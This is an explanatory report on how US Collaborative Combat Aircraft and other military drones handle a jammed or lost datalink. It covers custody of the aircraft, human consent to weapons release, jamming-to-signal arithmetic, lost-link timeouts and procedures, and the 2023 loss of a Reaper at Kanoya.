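# What autonomous combat wingmen do when their datalink is jammed or lost

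## What is an uncrewed wingman, and what does its pilot control?

An uncrewed wingman is a jet with nobody on board that flies missions with crewed fighters and takes tasks from a pilot or another controller. A radio connection called a datalink carries the tasks to the aircraft and its reports back. The US military calls these aircraft, and the programs that buy them, Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists air-to-air and air-to-ground combat, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance among their possible missions. The US Navy has begun similar work, and Australia has its own program built around the MQ-28 Ghost Bat.

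The word "wingman" comes from crewed flying, where fighters seldom go into combat alone. The smallest formation is a pair, led by one of the two pilots. The other, the wingman, holds a position off to one side, searches an assigned part of the sky, warns of threats and attacks the targets the leader hands over. An uncrewed wingman does some of that work and adds missiles and sensors to the formation.

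Air Force officials have estimated that a CCA costs roughly one-third as much as a crewed fighter, and no pilot dies if an enemy shoots one down. In the U.S. Air Force's *Senior Leaders hold Background Briefing on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2022), a transcript of four generals taking reporters' questions, Major General Scott Jobe argued that commanders can accept dangers for a CCA that they would not want to impose on a person. Jobe was then director of requirements at Air Combat Command, which oversees the US fighter force. The obvious place for a CCA is therefore ahead of the pilot controlling it, closer to the enemy's missiles and to any transmitter jamming the datalink.

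### Tasks instead of stick and throttle

Crews at ground control stations remotely operate the best-known military drones, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, for the whole mission. A fighter pilot is too busy flying a jet to do this, so the wingman needs orders that the pilot can give in a few seconds.

Jobe described a pilot taking off in an F-35, taking charge of a CCA and telling it to fly formation. The spacing and other parameters are already in the software, so the pilot does not have to supply them. Jobe counted automatic takeoff and landing, route and fuel planning, and holding an orbit at a given altitude among the simpler behaviors. Jobe expected control to be a mixture of "behavioral commands" and mission planning, and thought pilots were unlikely to steer the wingman with the fighter's own stick and throttle. The mission planning matters if the datalink is lost, because the aircraft still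 has whatever planners loaded before takeoff.

A pilot can control an uncrewed wingman with simple cockpit equipment. In trials, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to give orders to an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone that stood in for a CCA. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* explains that the orders passed through GRACE, a computing module that lets engineers add new software to the F-22.

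### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

Two layers of software carry out the pilot's order. Mission autonomy turns the order into tactical actions such as patrolling or intercepting. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and handles takeoff, navigation and landing. If the order is to patrol an area, mission autonomy sets where to fly the orbit, where to point the radar and how far to stay from the other aircraft. Flight autonomy then holds the speed and height and makes the turns.

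Shield AI (2026) says its mission autonomy program, Hivemind, can route an aircraft around no-fly zones, respond to unexpected conditions and finish a mission without human intervention, whereas a traditional autopilot only follows a preplanned route. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it shows what the Air Force wants to buy.

The Air Force deliberately keeps the two layers separate. Jobe compared the arrangement to a phone that accepts new apps, because engineers can add a skill without retesting all the flight controls. The service now buys mission autonomy as "software sold separately", in the words of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It requires every supplier to follow a government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so that one company's software will run on another company's aircraft.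 The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 test, a prototype built by the defense company Anduril switched in mid-flight between Hivemind and Anduril's own Lattice software and completed tasks with both. The tasks tested mission maneuvers and logic rather than basic flight stability, according to Calibre Defence's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI*.

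Flight autonomy does not need the pilot, so losing the datalink should not by itself bring the aircraft down. The loss does leave open whether the aircraft continues its last task, drops it or starts another. It seems reasonable to infer that the answer could also differ from one supplier's software to the next, unless the Air Force sets it in the flight layer or in a common requirement.

### What the datalink carries

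Jobe told the reporters in 2022 that the program's detailed requirements, including those for communications, were classified. The table therefore combines the generals' statements with inferences from the wingman's jobs.

| Direction | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| To the wingman | Tasks, such as joining formation or holding a patrol orbit | Stated in the 2022 briefing |
| To the wingman | The choice of a target, and consent to release a weapon | Stated in the 2022 briefing |
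| To the wingman | Tracks from other aircraft's sensors, and the positions of friendly aircraft | Inferred |
| To the pilot | The wingman's health and activity: position, fuel, faults, current task | The briefing mentions system states and activity; the detailed items are inferred |
| To the pilot | Tracks from the wingman's own sensors | Inferred from its role as an extra sensor |
| To the pilot | Confirmation that an order arrived | Inferred |

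A track is a sensor system's running record of one object's position, heading, speed, and perhaps identity. Tracks and friendly positions go out of date quickly. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometers an hour covers 15 kilometers in a minute, so after a few minutes without an update, a wingman's information about where its own side is may be badly wrong, except where its own sensors can fill the gap. Once the wingman's reports stop, the pilot cannot see how much fuel it has left, what its radar has found, or whether it received the last order.

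### Custody and consent

Custody means responsibility for a wingman, and it can pass from one controller to another. Jobe said in 2022 that the Air Force did not yet have good terminology for it, but defined it as holding the aircraft's command and control functions along with "all the management functions". The holder need not be a fighter pilot. In early simulations, CCAs were controlled by F-22 and F-35 pilots and by air battle managers, who direct other aircraft from an E-7 radar plane. Military Times (2026) describes a real flight in which a YFQ-42A, the CCA prototype from the drone maker General Atomics, carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours.

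Reporters also asked whether the Navy might hand its wingmen to an Air Force controller, or the reverse. Jobe thought it should work if both services used the same message formats and data standards, but said they did not yet do so.

All of this requires a working radio. Without one, a pilot can formally have custody of a wingman but be unable to control it. Another controller whose signal still gets through might take over, if the aircraft's software accepts the transfer and the people involved can agree on it.

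Custody determines who gives the aircraft orders. Military writers use separate terms, a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop", to describe how much the aircraft may do without a new order. With a human in the loop, the aircraft needs a person's approval before it takes a given step, such as releasing a missile. With a human on the loop, the aircraft can take that step by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

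While the datalink works, a wingman that needs the pilot's approval to fire can look much the same from the cockpit as one that fires unless the pilot objects. If the link is lost, the wingman that needs approval cannot fire, but the other still can, and the pilot has no way to stop it.

The generals were not consistent about whether they meant a human in the loop or on the loop. Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel promised a person in the loop who "consents to weapons coming off an airplane." Jobe, in the same session, spoke of a human "in or on the loop" and wanted the safeguard to cover some non-kinetic effects too (electronic attack is the usual example), since those could do as much harm if they went wrong. Asked how consent would work in a fast air battle, Jobe expected someone flying nearby to use a button or a designation on a screen. Jobe added that mission planning would probably be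 involved too, but the transcript then becomes inaudible. The gap matters because a person gives consent built into a mission plan before takeoff, so it does not depend on the radio.

These were early plans from a press briefing, not a specification. The main distinction in US weapons policy is instead whether an operator has selected the target.

### Where the US program stands in December 2026

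The program moved from prototypes to production in mid-June 2026, when the Air Force awarded contracts for both the aircraft and the mission autonomy software (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). General Atomics will build the FQ-42, which the Air Force has named Vengeance, and Anduril will build the FQ-44, or Fury. The prototypes have a Y prefix, as in YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.

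The U.S. Air Force aims to have more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to its contract announcement. The larger figure comes from a 2023 planning assumption, which the Congressional Research Service describes as two CCAs for each of about 500 advanced fighters. By September, the nearer-term goal had grown to at least 500 aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

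The software is less settled than the airframes. Six companies share the mission autonomy contract, and three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) have funding for a first six-month competitive phase. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027, so companies are still competing to supply much of the software that will control the first operational wingmen, with or without a datalink.

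An F-22 pilot first controlled an MQ-20 by tablet on October 21, 2025, during a flight over Nevada (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). In the summer of 2026, crewed fighters flew alongside both new prototypes but did not control them.

That changed in early October 2026, when an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in the air. The pilot gave high-level directives, which the onboard software interpreted and carried out in real time, according to an Air Force announcement reported in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026). Jobe had sketched this arrangement four years earlier, and it has now flown on an aircraft that the Air Force is buying. The trial was limited, however. The pilot had only one wingman, and the combat tasks were simulated, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For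 The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). The Air Force will at first pair its CCAs only with the F-22.

Soon afterward, on October 26, Shield AI's software flew several CCAs in formation, according to the company's account in Comoglio (2026), *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*. The CCAs also carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range, which means too far away for a pilot to see. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported the flight on November 10 as the first of its kind. In the latest news, from December 1, Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported that a YFQ-42A had launched an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target.

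### Two wingmen on patrol

In an invented example, the pilot of an F-22 controls two wingmen armed with air-to-air missiles and sends them ahead to patrol, one to the north and one to the south. The northern wingman's radar has found nothing. The southern wingman has just sent back the track of an unidentified aircraft. The link to both wingmen drops before the pilot has selected that aircraft as a target or ruled it out.

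The pilot cannot immediately tell whether jamming, a faulty radio or the loss of the wingmen cut the link. If the wingmen are intact, they are still flying, each with its last task in memory and its missiles on board. They might continue the patrol, return toward the F-22 or head for home, and the southern one might turn toward the unidentified aircraft or away from it. The pilot cannot choose among these actions while the link is down, so what the wingmen do depends on software and settings that other people prepared and on orders the pilot gave while the link still worked.

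A human wingman with a dead radio would still be an officer who could weigh the situation and answer for the decision afterward, but an uncrewed wingman has no such standing. According to Military Times, the purpose of teaming fighters with drones is to let pilots delegate tactical tasks while they retain command authority. With a working link, a pilot can do both. Once the link is lost, the drone continues the delegated task, but the pilot can no longer exercise that authority. It is then unclear whether the F-22 pilot still commands the two aircraft or whether someone handed that command to the machines before they took off.

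## How does a datalink fail, and how does the aircraft know?

When a datalink fails, the pilot stops getting reports and the wingman stops getting orders, but neither can directly observe why. Jamming, a mountain, a steep turn or a loose cable can all cause the same loss of contact.

### Causes of silence

Jamming means transmitting radio energy so that a receiver cannot pick out the signal meant for it. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025) distinguishes broadband jamming, which spreads noise over a wide range of frequencies, from narrowband jamming, which concentrates power on the few frequencies that one link uses. A reactive jammer transmits only after it detects a signal, which makes the jammer harder to detect, according to *A Survey of UAV Communication Networks* (2026).

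Terrain and the horizon also block datalinks, because the signals travel in nearly straight lines. Two jets at 10,000 meters can in principle stay in line of sight at more than 800 km, but a wingman flying low behind a ridge may lose its link to a fighter only a few tens of kilometers away. The wingman can also block its own signal when it banks, because a wing or the fuselage may come between its antenna and the fighter. Engineers call this airframe shadowing.

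A datalink can also go silent without failing, because a pilot may stop transmitting on purpose to keep an enemy from locating the aircraft by its signal. The table shows what each cause would look like to the wingman. Its entries are inferred from how radios work, because no CCA program has published such a list.

| Cause | What the wingman's receiver picks up | Possible clue |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Strong energy with no readable message | Reception improves as the wingman moves away from the jammer |
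| Terrain or the horizon | Little or nothing | A terrain map and the fighter's last known position |
| The wingman's own wing or fuselage | Little or nothing, usually for seconds | The signal returns when the wings are level |
| Faulty radio, antenna or cable | Nothing, or garbled messages | A failed self-test, or a second radio that still works |
| Loss of the controlling fighter | Nothing from that fighter | Messages from other aircraft still arrive |
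| Deliberate radio silence | Nothing from that fighter | A period of silence in the mission plan |

An equipment fault spoiled part of an early US test. On December 9, 2020, a Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, flew with F-22 and F-35 fighters over Arizona, carrying gatewayONE, a payload meant to translate between the two fighters' incompatible datalinks. According to the U.S. Air Force's *gatewayONE and attritableONE test moves joint force one step closer to "IoT.mil"*, the payload lost connectivity shortly after takeoff, and the team met 9 of its 18 test objectives. A second gateway on the ground passed a target cue from an F-35 to an F-22.

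Will Roper, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, thought a connector had come loose during the Valkyrie's rocket-assisted takeoff, C4ISRNET's *Here's why the Valkyrie drone couldn't translate between an F-35 and F-22* (2020) reported. The gateway worked when the aircraft landed, and neither Roper nor the Air Force mentioned jamming. The Valkyrie meanwhile kept flying autonomously in formation, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Successful attritableONE (XQ-58 Valkyrie) return to flight test enables formation flight*. That is weak evidence about lost links, because the gateway was a payload that carried data between other aircraft, and nobody reported losing the Valkyrie's own command link.

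### Telling the causes apart

According to *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), jamming makes a drone and its control station simply appear disconnected. The drone then usually starts sending messages to search for the station. These transmissions might reveal the position of a wingman near enemy receivers.

*The Feasibility of Launching and Detecting Jamming Attacks in Wireless Networks* (Xu, Trappe and colleagues, 2005) measured how hard it is to diagnose a jammed link. The researchers placed two small sensor radios 30 inches apart and built four kinds of jammer to disrupt them. With a reactive jammer about a meter away, none of the packets arrived, even though the sender transmitted at least 99 percent of them and everything seemed normal from its side. When the researchers moved the jammer to about 1.4 meters away,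 at least 98 percent of the packets arrived.

No single measurement reliably identified jamming, including signal strength and the time a radio spent waiting for a clear channel. The share of packets delivered could distinguish jamming from a congested network, but not from radios that had moved apart. The researchers therefore combined measurements. Jamming is likely if packets fail while the received signal is strong, and it is a reasonable suspicion if packets fail from a sender that should be close by.

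These were tiny radios on a bench, far less capable than a fighter's datalink, but the ambiguity still applies because a wingman and its fighter are always moving. The location check also gets less reliable as the wingman's record of the fighter's position gets older.

Machine learning may help classify interference. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) calls it promising but limited by the computing power on small drones. A jet has more room for computers, but software would still struggle to distinguish a fighter that the enemy has shot down from one whose pilot has chosen to stay silent.

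### How much jamming a link can tolerate

Engineers compare the strength of the jamming with the strength of the wanted signal at the receiver. The textbook formula is:

J/S = (jammer's effective power / sender's effective power) × (link distance / jammer distance)²

Effective power is the power a transmitter sends toward the receiver, including any focusing by its antenna. Link distance is the distance from the sender to the receiver, and jammer distance is the distance from the jammer to the same receiver. The distances are squared because radio energy spreads over an area that grows with the square of distance. Signals between two aircraft high above the ground closely follow this rule. For radios near the ground, *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) uses a formula in which power falls with the fourth power of distance.

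A jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) of 1 means the jamming is as strong as the signal. A simple radio is likely to fail above 1, but a protected datalink can tolerate a higher ratio.

In an invented example, the jammer is 100 times as powerful as the fighter's radio and 200 km from the wingman, and the datalink works up to a J/S of 10. Setting 100 × (d / 200)² equal to 10 gives a link distance, d, of about 63 km. Orders get through only if the fighter is within that distance of the wingman. If the jammer moves to 100 km from the wingman, the limit halves to about 32 km.

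If the fighter is 70 km behind the wingman, on a straight line leading away from the jammer, the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) at the wingman is 12.3, which is too high for the fighter's orders to get through. The wingman's reports still arrive because the fighter, which receives them, is 270 km from the jammer. At that distance from the jammer, and if the wingman's radio is as powerful as its own, the fighter could receive reports from up to about 85 km away.

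| Fighter's distance behind the wingman | J/S at the wingman | J/S at the fighter | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 6.3 | 4.0 | Orders and reports |
| 70 km | 12.3 | 6.7 | Reports only |
| 100 km | 25.0 | 11.1 | Nothing |

As the fighter drops back, it also gets farther from the jammer, so it keeps receiving the wingman's reports until it is about 92 km behind. Between 63 and 92 km, the pilot can monitor the wingman but cannot give it orders. Since wingmen are supposed to fly ahead of their pilots, this kind of one-way link could be common.

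A link can also fail in the other direction, from the aircraft to the operator. *Introduction to Electronic Warfare Modeling and Simulation* states the rule for both directions: "you always jam the receiver not the transmitter." In an example from the textbook *EW 102*, the jammer attacks a drone's downlink by targeting the receiver at the ground station. The drone might then receive every order while the operator gets no reply and could easily conclude that the drone was lost.

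In the invented example, the pilot could restore the orders by flying about 7 km closer or by transmitting with about a quarter more power. Warrington uses the term "burn through" for the point at which the signal is at least as strong as the jamming. But flying closer puts the pilot in more danger, and a stronger transmission makes the fighter easier to find. The pilot would also have to guess how much closer to fly or how much power to add, since nobody is likely to know the jammer's exact power and position.

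### From silence to lost link

When no messages arrive, the aircraft's software cannot distinguish a failed link from a pilot who is not sending anything. The controller's radio therefore sends a short check signal, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and the aircraft measures the time since the last valid one. When that time reaches a set limit, called the timeout, the aircraft enters the lost-link state.

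The US Air Force is not known to have published the timeout for any CCA, but open-source autopilots show how the method works. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a manual page for remotely operated submarines, gives a default timeout of five seconds. The same timer runs out whether the operator has switched off the control station or the vehicle has gone out of range, so the software can act without diagnosing the cause.

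Most systems add a waiting period, because a link at the edge of its range can drop and return repeatedly. Without one, a wingman could start its lost-link behavior, receive a heartbeat, resume its task and lose the link again a few seconds later. Each turn would also point its antennas in a new direction, which might cut the link again. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the manual for another open-source autopilot, describes a drone that holds its position for a set number of seconds before it acts on the loss, which gives the operator time to notice and intervene. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a short phase followed by a long one, for much the same reason.

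With invented settings, the sequence for a wingman might run like this:

1. The fighter sends a heartbeat every second. The last valid one arrives at time zero.
2. At 10 seconds the timeout expires, and the wingman enters the lost-link state.
3. For another 20 seconds it circles and listens for a valid signal.
4. At 30 seconds it begins its lost-link behavior.
5. If a signal returns at any point after the timeout, the wingman checks who sent it before accepting new orders.

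The last step, authentication, protects against spoofing, in which an enemy sends false signals that a receiver accepts as real. A sender can attach to each message a code that only the holder of a secret key could compute. A time stamp can also let the receiver reject an old order that an enemy has recorded and replayed. Authentication doesn't protect against jamming, because a jammer can drown out a message without having to forge one.

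Civil aviation has formal rules for the same sequence. *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), a set of standards from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, covers civil remotely piloted aircraft, not military wingmen, and has an applicability date of November 26, 2026. Under these standards, an interrupted link puts the system into a "decision state", and the link counts as lost only when a set decision time runs out. A link that still carries messages can count as interrupted if they arrive too late or with too many errors.

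ICAO also requires that the aircraft be able to confirm at any time that an authorized station controls it. After a lost link, normal control resumes only after the signal returns and the remote pilot takes an action. A fighter pilot could perhaps do this by pressing one button, but might have to delay even that during a fight.

### Choosing the timeout

If the timeout is too short, the wingman treats harmless gaps as lost links. For example, if its own wing blocks the antenna for eight seconds during a turn, a five-second timeout puts it into the lost-link state. Without a waiting period before it acts, it might then leave a patrol that the pilot still needs.

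If the timeout is too long, the wingman keeps acting on old orders. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, a manual page from a maker of small drones, gives a default of 60 seconds, compared with ArduPilot's 5. At 900 km/h, a jet flies almost 14 km in the extra 55 seconds. If the pilot had sent an order to turn back from a missile battery, the battery could shoot the jet down in that time.

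The right timeout also depends on the kind of order. PX4's guidance is to keep it short for manual control, because the drone keeps following the operator's last stick position until the timer runs out. A wingman circling over a fixed area can safely continue for longer. Mission planners might therefore do better to set a separate timeout for each task or phase of the flight.

Planned radio silence needs separate treatment. PX4 lets users choose flight modes in which losing the datalink triggers no response. Planners could do the same for a wingman whose pilot intends to stay silent for ten minutes, but the wingman would then not respond to a real failure during that time.

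A system that only counts the seconds since the last heartbeat can also miss intermittent jamming. If an enemy repeatedly jams for four seconds and stops for one, a heartbeat can get through in each gap and reset the timer. Even a five-second timeout might then never expire, although the link would lose most of its messages. This is one reason to measure link quality too. ICAO requires an alert to the remote pilot when quality falls below the required level.

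A link that fails in only one direction causes a similar problem. If the wingman's reports stop getting through but it still receives heartbeats, its timer never runs out and it carries on as normal. Engineers can deal with this by having each side include in its messages whether it is receiving the other's.

In civil aviation, ICAO's standards let the decision time vary with the needs of the airspace. As of April 2026, the responsible panel was still developing performance values for the link (Diotalevi, 2026, *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*). Military planners have a harder job because an enemy may be choosing how long the interruptions last.

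### Remedies and their limits

In frequency hopping, the sender and receiver jump between channels in a sequence computed from a shared secret. A jammer without the sequence has to spread its power over all the channels. In the invented example, hopping over ten channels would cut the jamming in each channel to a tenth and extend the range for orders from 63 km to 200 km.

A reactive jammer must detect each hop before it can try to follow it. With the fighter 70 km behind the wingman, the path from fighter to jammer to wingman is 400 km longer than the direct path. The jamming therefore arrives at least 1.3 milliseconds after the signal, and any hop shorter than that is over before the jamming reaches the wingman. The delay shrinks when the jammer is closer, and a powerful enough broadband jammer does not need to follow the hops.

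MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Waveform for protected tactical satellite communication achieves several firsts* describes a 2025 demonstration of frequency hopping under varying levels of interference. The demonstration involved satellite terminals, so it is weak evidence of how a fighter's link to its wingman would perform.

A directional antenna pointed at the sender picks up less energy from other directions. According to RF Essentials, a reference site on radio engineering, this weakens jamming by 10 to 20 decibels relative to the signal, or a factor of 10 to 100. The benefit mostly disappears if the jammer and the sender lie in the same direction.

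When the jammer is ahead of the wingman and the fighter is behind it, the wingman can point its antenna backward and reject much of the jamming. The fighter has to point its antenna forward, toward both the wingman and the jammer beyond it. Directional reception would therefore protect the fighter's orders much better than the wingman's reports. The wingman also has to know where to point its antenna, which gets harder once its information about the fighter's position is out of date.

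Another aircraft can relay messages between the fighter and the wingman. If it flies halfway between them in the 70 km example, each hop is 35 km and J/S at the wingman falls from 12.3 to 3.1, well within the radio's tolerance. A relay can also carry signals around a mountain.

However, a relay is an additional aircraft that must be kept in position and that an enemy can jam or shoot down. *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (Al-Kamali, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a US military requirement for links that are available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about a third of a second of outage per hour. It also finds that research on drone radio channels mostly assumes there is no hostile interference. A relay can also fail without enemy action, as the gateway on the Valkyrie did.

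Low-orbit satellites can connect aircraft that are far beyond each other's horizon, and in a large constellation, others can take over if one becomes unavailable. An antenna on top of the wingman can also point away from jammers on the ground. But a satellite 600 km away delivers a signal about 73 times weaker than a fighter 70 km away with the same effective power, so these links depend heavily on well-aimed antennas. An enemy can also jam the satellite's receiver.

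General Atomics tried such a link with an MQ-20 Avenger in the air and an F-35 on the ground. A pilot in the F-35's cockpit used a tablet to order maneuvers and change the drone's route, according to the company's *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Controls General Atomics Drone in CCA Autonomy Test* reports that the MQ-20 sent back its location, altitude and speed. General Atomics announced the test on May 27, 2026, but did not give the flight date.

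Military Aerospace's *GA-ASI, U.S. Air Force demonstrate advanced crewed-uncrewed teaming* says this type of link is designed for places where jamming may occur, but none of the accounts reports any jamming during the test. The test showed that the link can carry orders and reports, but not how well it resists enemy jamming. The same is true of an April 2026 flight in which a US Marine controlled a Valkyrie over a beyond-line-of-sight link. The aircraft carried out electronic warfare tasks, but the company's account in Seapower's *USMC Valkyrie Demonstrates Beyond-Line-Of-Sight C2 in Flight at Test Range* does not mention any jamming of the aircraft's link.

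**Automatic switching.** An aircraft with several radios can switch to another path when one fails. RTX's research company BBN Technologies demonstrated automatic switching under jamming with a system called PACE4ACE. According to Raytheon's *RTX's BBN Technologies unveils auto-switching system that keeps critical data alive* (2026), four widely separated sites stayed connected, and when jamming hit any of the high-capacity links, the system instantly switched to the next workable one without an operator's help. It can use links ranging from satellite connections to low-power tactical radios.

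Of the three US tests, this is the most relevant to a jammed datalink, but the account comes from the developer, which gave no figures for the strength of the jamming or the length of any interruption. The test connected sites, and the company did not mention a wingman. Fast-moving aircraft that bank and block their own antennas would be a harder test.

Switching links can itself interrupt the connection. ICAO recommends keeping switches to a minimum and requires that the remote pilot first receive enough information to confirm that the new link is good enough. A fighter pilot may have no time for that check, so a wingman would probably need to switch automatically. The backup may also be much slower than the link it replaces. A low-power radio could carry a short order to hold a patrol orbit but might not carry the wingman's radar tracks, leaving the pilot able to control the wingman but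 not see what it had found.

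## What do today's remotely piloted aircraft do when the link is lost?

Once the lost-link timer has run out, most large military drones fly a route that their crew stored on board beforehand. The usual routine has four stages:

1. The aircraft holds its course for a short time, in case the signal returns.
2. It climbs or turns toward a place where reception should be better.
3. It follows the stored route to a holding point and circles there, still listening for a signal.
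4. If nothing arrives by a set time, it goes home and lands by itself. An aircraft that cannot land by itself ends the flight at a place where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Lost-link procedures differ between aircraft. The US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the loss of an MQ-9 Reaper in Japan in August 2023 describes the Reaper's. When the uplink, the half of the datalink that carries the crew's commands, times out, the flight computer starts its lost-link logic. If the aircraft is low, it climbs to a preset altitude on a preset heading, usually that of the runway. It then begins the stored route, which the Air Force calls the emergency mission. If the uplink returns at any point, the routine resets. The pilot then regains direct control, unless the aircraft was already flying autonomously when the link dropped.

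### Who loads the route and keeps it current

The crew sets up the emergency mission before takeoff. The US Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023) requires every flight plan to cover it, along with items such as weather and fuel. Other people may do the planning, but the pilot in command is ultimately responsible for it. Reaper flights can outlast a crew's shift, so each outgoing crew must also brief the next one on the emergency mission.

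During the flight, crews check the status of the emergency mission at least once an hour, and pilots change its route to avoid bad weather, threats, high ground and restricted airspace. On the way home, they delete each waypoint as the aircraft passes it, until the remaining route lies within direct radio range of the crew that will land the aircraft, typically about 130 km. Without these deletions, a Reaper that lost its link near home might turn around and fly back to a point it had passed hours earlier.

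The rules are stricter near the ground, where the turn onto the stored route could cause a crash. Reapers flying low must stay at least one nautical mile (1.85 km) from any terrain that rises to within 1,000 feet of their altitude. A crew that is maneuvering freely must add room for wind drift and for the turns the aircraft would make if it lost the link. A crew following a planned route with an up-to-date emergency mission does not need the extra room, because the aircraft would continue along the same route.

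An aircraft with an outdated route would presumably fly it anyway. For example, a crew might load a route home through a valley that is clear at takeoff. Ten hours later, a thunderstorm fills the valley and an enemy has moved a missile battery under the route. The crew can send a new route only if it learns of this while the link still works. A slow or intermittent link causes a similar problem, because the crew may not know whether its last change reached the aircraft.

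### What has to be settled before takeoff

NATO's *STANAG 4671*, first issued in 2009 and since revised, is an airworthiness standard for fixed-wing military drones that regularly share airspace with other traffic. Its first edition covers aircraft of 150 to 20,000 kg. It requires an approved strategy for losing the datalink, set out in the flight manual. The aircraft must automatically try to reconnect to its original control station or any other available one, and the crew must get a visible and audible warning.

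Under the guidance attached to the standard, the aircraft might, for example, fly to a site where a fatality is unlikely, fly a return course to regain the link, or orbit a chosen waypoint. The aircraft should store the flight path on board. The control station should also use the mission plan, the progress made before the loss and the lost-link strategy to predict the aircraft's position and show it to the crew, though the prediction will be reliable only if the aircraft follows the plan.

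The same edition ranks failures by the harm they could do to people on the ground, since nobody is on board. The worst category includes potentially fatal flight outside the planned or contingency routes. A forced landing that destroys the aircraft but should spare everyone on the ground ranks lower.

Air traffic rules have the same aim. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operational Approval* (2013), a notice from the US civil airspace regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), stated that the purpose of any lost-link procedure was to keep flights "predictable". The notice expired a year later. Under it, the FAA's drone office agreed on the route, the orbit points and the places to end the flight with air traffic control in advance, and operators had to follow the approved procedure. After losing its link, the aircraft had to keep following its last clearance long enough for controllers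 to move other traffic out of the way. It was supposed to avoid sudden reversals and altitude changes, and its orbit points could not lie on published airways. A drone that lost its link inside a restricted area generally had to stay there.

The FAA's notice also limited flights outside restricted areas to drones whose pilots could intervene directly. It exempted drones that had lost their link, because the pilot might be "technically considered out-of-the-loop." The FAA thus accepted that an aircraft could fly for a time without a pilot's control, provided that people had agreed beforehand what it would do.

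Under the FAA's current rules for US controllers (*Section 2. Beacon/ADS-B Systems*), a drone may signal a lost link by sending code 7400 from its transponder, a radio that identifies aircraft to radar. The controller then looks up the procedure for that flight and makes the arrangements the drone needs to follow it. Britain adopted the same code as an emergency signal in May 2026. According to the UK CAA's *Addition of SSR A7400 as a Special Purpose Code* (2026), operators flying beyond visual range in controlled airspace brief controllers before the flight on what the drone will do. If the drone then flies a different path, controllers treat it as an unknown aircraft.

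This preparation is necessary partly because no single routine applies to every drone. *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012), a George Mason University graduate project for the research organization MITRE, warned that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made drones less predictable for controllers. RTCA, a US standards body, has since published guidance for civil drones that is meant to be as straightforward as the rules for a crewed aircraft with a failed radio, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link*. In March 2026, the UK CAA noted that ICAO was still working on a common procedure.

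Differences matter most near busy airports, where controllers guide arriving aircraft with frequent spoken instructions on heading and altitude. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures* (LC2L means lost command and control link) warns that a drone unable to take these instructions could be "extremely disruptive" there.

### The accident at Kanoya

On August 22, 2023, a Reaper was returning to Kanoya Air Base in Japan. The crew had planned an automatic landing, but the aircraft approached too high, so the pilot landed it manually. It touched down normally but was wrecked within half a minute.

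The US Air Force investigation reconstructed the sequence to the second. The right-hand column shows which throttle setting the engine was following.

| Seconds after touchdown | Event | Throttle setting in effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The wheels touch the runway, and the pilot pulls the throttle lever back | Idle, set by the pilot |
| 3 | The uplink drops, and the lost-link logic starts a go-around, meaning it abandons the landing to climb away | Full power, set by the aircraft |
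| 12 | The aircraft lifts off | Full power, set by the aircraft |
| 18 | The uplink returns, and control goes back to the pilot's lever | Idle, set by the pilot |
| 22 | The aircraft reaches its highest point and stalls | Idle, set by the pilot |
| 29 | The pilot pushes the lever fully forward and raises the nose steeply | Full power, set by the pilot |

In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Raising the nose made the stall worse, and the aircraft hit the runway 33 seconds after it had first touched down. The landing gear collapsed. The Reaper then veered off the runway and struck a light box, which tore off part of its left wing. Nobody was hurt. The Air Force put the loss at $21.5 million.

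The president of the investigation board found two causes. One was the loss of the uplink, and the other was that the pilot did not carry out the go-around procedure and the sensor operator, the second crew member, did not check the throttle and pitch settings. Reaper crews have two standard responses when a landing aircraft loses its uplink. They can push their own throttle forward to match the power the aircraft has set, or switch off the ground antenna terminal so that the link cannot come back. Either would probably have prevented the stall.

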